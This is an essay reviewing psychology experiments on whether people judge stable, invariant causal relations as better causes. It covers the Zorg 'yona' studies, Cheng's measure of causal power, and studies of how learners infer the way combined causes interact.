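If invariance is part of what causal claims mean, people should be less willing to call a relation causal when it holds in fewer circumstances. Psychologists have tested this prediction, and also whether people learning about a cause assume from the start that it works the same way everywhere.

### Sore antennas on planet Zorg

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, asked 182 people in the United States to imagine being scientists on a planet called Zorg. Lizard-like animals called zelmos sometimes get sore antennas, and the scientists suspect that eating a plant called the yona causes this. In a first trial, 200 zelmos ate a diet with or without yonas, chosen at random, and the yonas raised the rate of soreness by about 0.4. A second trial used 400 zelmos. By mistake, half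 of them drank salty water and half fresh, both of which zelmos drink in the wild. Participants saw the results for each kind of water separately. The figures below, from a sample set of results, show how much the yonas raised the rate of soreness.

| | Salty water | Fresh water | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable relation | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Unstable relation | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Each participant read four such stories, two with a stable relation and two with an unstable one. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with a claim that did not mention the water. Some participants rated a general claim that eating yonas causes sore antennas in zelmos. Others rated a claim about Timmy, a zelmo with sore antennas who had eaten yonas and drunk an unknown kind of water. Some participants rated causal claims and others rated explanations.

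Ratings were much lower for unstable relations, and the type of claim made no reliable difference. According to the study's online supplement, *Stability in Causal Relationships*, general claims about unstable relations averaged 3.62, below the midpoint of the scale. Participants also understood the role of the water. They rated their agreement that zelmos that had eaten yonas, drunk salty water and developed sore antennas would still have developed them without the salty water. Agreement averaged 5.48 for stable relations and 3.41 for unstable ones.

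Both relations pass Woodward's minimal test for causation, because assigning diets at random is an intervention and the yonas made a difference overall. The experiment varied background stability, and it shows that people care about such stability even when a relation passes the test.

### Counting zelmos or counting circumstances

A relation that holds only in salty water also holds for only half of the zelmos, so participants may have been responding to the number of zelmos affected. Vasilyeva and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 393 people, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the zelmos drank the water in which yonas worked. Unstable relations got lower ratings in all three versions, and the percentage had no reliable effect.

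However, to keep the average effect at about 0.31, the researchers had to weaken the effect in the affected group from 0.97 to 0.61 to 0.44 as that group grew. This could have hidden an influence of the group's relative size. They therefore ran another experiment that kept the effect in that group at about 0.73. The penalty for instability still did not shrink as the group grew.

A follow-up with 166 people tested whether learning anything new about an outcome lowers confidence in its cause. Some participants learned that the yonas' effect depended on the temperature, and others learned that temperature affected soreness independently of yonas. Ratings for yonas dropped only in the first case.

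It is harder to rule out that people take "yonas cause sore antennas" to cover every zelmo. On that reading, any group of exceptions makes the claim false, whatever its size, so we would expect the results of the second experiment. The ratings for Timmy are better evidence against this reading, because a claim about one animal has no exceptions. The yonas were also about equally likely to have made the difference in his case whether the relation was stable or unstable. In one set of results from the second experiment, 392 zelmos that ate yonas became sore when the relation was unstable, 181 more than in the group without yonas. When it was stable, 388 became sore, 185 more than in the group without yonas. The excess is 46% of the sore zelmos that ate yonas in the unstable version and 48% in the stable one.

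### Acting on a stable cause

People might also rate a claim lower because it leaves out something a helpful speaker would have mentioned, such as the salty water. So a third experiment, with 201 people, asked participants to make a choice as well as judge a claim. They read about an invented trial in which folate, a B vitamin, doubled average bone density. In one version, folate worked equally well for people with either variant of a gene, while in the other it worked only for people with variant A, who made up half the population.

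When the relation was unstable, participants' agreement that folate increases bone density was about half a standard deviation lower. They were also less willing to consider taking folate themselves, by 0.42 of a standard deviation, and that choice involved no speaker who could have left something out. But stability had no reliable effect on their interest in a free brochure or in joining a clinical trial.

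Vasilyeva and colleagues regard taking folate as equally worthwhile in both versions, because participants did not know which variant they had and the average benefit was the same. This assumes that equal increases in bone density are equally valuable. If only carriers of variant A respond, their density has to triple for the overall average to double. Someone who mainly wants to avoid fractures could sensibly prefer a certain doubling to an even chance of tripling or no change. The choice may reflect caution about risk rather than a preference for stable causes.

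Young children do not fully share adults' preference for stable causes. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues (2021) asked 141 children aged four to seven to explain observations and design interventions in new settings. The children's reliance on stability changed with age, and their preferences depended heavily on how strong a cause seemed on average.

### Causal power

The psychologist Patricia Cheng approaches invariance from the side of learning. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, she measures the strength of a cause by its causal power:

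power = (rate with the cause − rate without it) / (1 − rate without it)

Suppose the proportion of patients who get a headache is 0.5 without a drug and 0.75 with it. The difference is 0.25, and the power is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. We divide by 0.5 because half the patients who took the drug would have had a headache anyway, so the drug could show its effect only in the other half, and it gave half of those a headache.

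In another hospital, 0.8 of patients get headaches without the drug. If the drug's power is still 0.5, it will give a headache to half of the remaining 0.2, for a total of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Adding the old difference of 0.25 instead would give a rate of 1.05, which is impossible.

The prediction of 0.9 assumes that the drug's power is the same in both hospitals. The calculation for the first hospital already relied on a similar assumption, because nobody can see what the drug does to a patient who would have had a headache anyway. That calculation also requires other causes of headaches to be equally common with and without the drug. Woodward, in his post *Invariance*, distinguishes two kinds of invariance here. The drug's effect must not depend either on how many people take it or on how common the other causes are. He reports that, in a range of cases, causal power matches people's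 judgments of strength better than the simple difference does.

If strength is measured as causal power, the ratings on Zorg may have reflected average strength after all. In the results used for Timmy, the yonas' power is 0.75 in salty water and 0 in fresh when the relation is unstable, an average of 0.38. When it is stable, the powers are 0.46 and 0.48, an average of 0.47. Someone who averaged the powers for the two kinds of water would rate the unstable relation lower even if they didn't care about stability. Vasilyeva and colleagues answer that the difference in ratings should then have varied with how common each kind of water was, and they found no reliable variation. This makes the explanation less likely, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

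### What to expect if nothing interacts

Park, McGillivray and colleagues (2022), in *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration*, argue that people use invariance as a default. To notice that two causes interact, a learner has to know what would happen if they didn't. Two lamps that each cast 1,000 lumens should together cast 2,000, and if they cast only 1,500, perhaps they dim when the room is bright. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the rule is different. If the causes have powers p and q and nothing else is at work, the outcome should occur at a rate of

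p + q − pq

With powers of 0.8 and 0.5, this gives 0.9, as in the second hospital. Both rules express the assumption that each cause works as it would alone.

Park and colleagues tested whether people switch between the rules. Forty-eight students played an allergist's assistant and saw a patient's face with up to seven red dots. For half the students, more pollen brought more dots. For the rest, there were no dots below a certain level of pollen and seven above it. Everyone then saw that one food, A, produced seven dots and that A with another food, X, also produced seven.

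If reactions come in degrees, a harmful X should have added some dots, so X is probably harmless. If a reaction either happens or doesn't, A was already enough to cause it, so X might be harmful too. The formula for power gives X a value of (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), which is undefined. Students rated the chance that X alone would cause a reaction at 27 out of 100 when reactions came in degrees and 40 when they didn't.

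Park and colleagues had predicted this difference, but the evidence for it is modest. They used one-sided tests, and the overall test of whether ratings of the foods differed between the groups was not significant. The students might also have learned from ordinary life that graded effects usually add up and all-or-nothing ones do not. Both groups saw the same information about the foods, but the experiment could not remove their earlier experience. Park and colleagues reject this explanation mainly on theoretical grounds, arguing that whether causes interact depends on how people have defined them, and that many familiar causes, such as sunlight and soil for a forest, do interact.

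They also conjecture that the difference may explain why 15 studies of rodents failed to reproduce a well-known effect, in which animals that have learned that one signal precedes a shock often learn little about a second signal added to it. A rat might treat the shock as all-or-nothing or as one level of pain among many. Only in the second case could it conclude from the lack of extra pain that the new signal adds nothing.

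### When two causes do less than expected

Another experiment by Park and colleagues gives better evidence against learning by simple addition or by similarity. Students read hospital records of patients with invented proteins in their blood. In the main group, 75% of patients with protein R alone had high blood pressure, and so did 75% of those with protein S alone. If the proteins work independently, the rate for patients with both should be about 94% (0.75 + 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.75). Students estimated 90% before seeing any such patients.

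Participants then saw that the rate for both together was only 0.75. Their estimate for S alone fell from 0.78 to 0.68, but it hardly changed in a control group where R was harmless. In a separate experiment, high blood pressure always occurred with each protein alone and with the pair, and nobody lowered their estimate for S.

| | R, S and the pair all at 75% | R, S and the pair all at 100% |
|---|---|---|
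| Strengths simply add up | Estimate should fall | Estimate should fall |
| Learning by similarity | No change | No change |
| Each cause works independently | Estimate should fall | No change |
| What students did | Estimate fell | No change |

The theory that strengths add up is a standard model of conditioning, in which learners adjust the strengths whenever their sum differs from the outcome. In the similarity theory, patients with both proteins count as a separate pattern, so seeing them does not change what a learner thinks about patients with only one.

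Addition with a limit of 1 would also produce the students' pattern of revision. But it predicts an estimate of 1 for the pair before the students had seen it, and their average estimate of 0.90 was reliably lower. More seriously, the instructions told students that the earlier records might contain errors. This encouraged them to revise the strength of each protein, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would otherwise have concluded that the proteins interfere with each other.

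### Treating a combination as one cause

Causes often interact, and learners must then decide how much of the invariance assumption to keep. Bye and Cheng (2022) studied this in *Causal invariance guides inference of empirical integration rules*, with 254 people playing medical researchers. One group learned that certain mineral supplements caused stomach ache by themselves. The other group learned that only certain pairs caused it, and that neither supplement in a pair had any effect alone.

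Everyone then learned about two new supplements, J and K. Patients who took the familiar supplements O and P together had no stomach ache, but most of those who took all four did. Of the 18 people who had clearly learned the rule about pairs, 14 expected J and K to cause stomach ache without O and P. They then learned that J and K together did cause it and that J alone did not. Only one of the 18 expected K alone to cause it. In the other group, nearly everyone who had learned the rule expected stomach ache both from J and K together and from K alone.

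The people who had learned about pairs therefore treated K as a part that needed a partner, but treated J and K together as a complete cause that did not need O and P. If they had applied their rule about combinations at every level, they would have expected J and K to need O and P as well. Someone guessing from past experience would also have expected J and K to be harmless on their own, because most pairs had been.

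The sample is small, since only 18 of the 128 people in that group met all the criteria for having learned the rule, though a larger group that met a looser criterion gave similar answers. Invariance alone does not pick out J and K, either. O and J might have been the harmful pair, and that pair too could have worked the same way whatever else the patients took. Participants may have kept J and K together partly because the question presented them together. The study also reproduced results from an earlier experiment by Bye, Chuang and Cheng, in *When and Why Do Reasoners Generalize Causal Integration Functions?*

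People can go further and redefine the cause. Park and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that fibre keeps blood sugar down, and then finds that whole fruit does this but juice with the same amount of pulp does not. The relation becomes invariant again if the cause is redefined as fibre in intact cell walls, which slows the absorption of sugar. With this definition, the person can also predict that crushing the cells should matter for apple sauce but not for guacamole, because avocados contain little sugar.

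*Nodes from Arrows*, a talk given in May 2026, described an experiment on this kind of revision. Participants learned about some causes that worked independently and others that interacted. In both cases, their judgments about new combinations suggested that they had changed what they counted as the cause and kept the assumption of invariance. A network model built on this idea did better than models of learning by association and Bayesian models in which learners adopt whatever rule of combination the data support.

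Such results need careful interpretation, because almost any interaction looks invariant once someone counts the whole combination as one cause. The claim that people aim for invariance is testable only if redefining the cause changes their predictions about new cases. The experiments with new combinations therefore matter more than people's descriptions of what they have already seen.

### From judgments to causation

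The experiments on Zorg fit Woodward's later view of stability as a matter of degree. They do not test his strong thesis about what causal claims mean, since every relation that participants compared passes his test. His view fits less well with another result from the second experiment, which also asked how likely it was that there was some causal relation between yonas and soreness. Ratings for unstable relations averaged only 4.53 out of 7, lower than for stable ones. If the existence of a causal relation is a yes-or-no matter, the strong effect in one group of zelmos should have settled it. People may not separate the existence of a causal relation from its stability as sharply as Woodward does, or they may have taken the question to be about zelmos in general.

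Ratings of agreement also depend on more than meaning. A local might hesitate to tell a visitor that a bridge leads to the island if the bridge is open only in summer, but being open all year is not part of what "bridge" means. People may likewise avoid an unstable causal claim because it is unhelpful. Similarly, the evidence that learners assume invariance does not show that it is part of their concept of a cause, since it could be just a working assumption. Most of these participants were American internet users or university students, so the results may not describe everyone's concept.

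None of this could refute a theory like Dowe's, which is not about how people think of causation. Ichien and Cheng extend their argument for assuming invariance to statistical inference. They think that without this assumption, statistical inference would not even aim at beliefs that hold in new settings. Cheng, in *Humans’ Invariance Assumption*, calls the assumption "both rational and crucial" and suggests that people who develop formal methods could learn from everyday thinking here. That is a good reason to look for invariant causes, but it does not guarantee that any exist. If the drug had no effect on the patients in the second hospital, their rate of headaches would stay at 0.8, and the prediction of 0.9 would be wrong even if it was rational.
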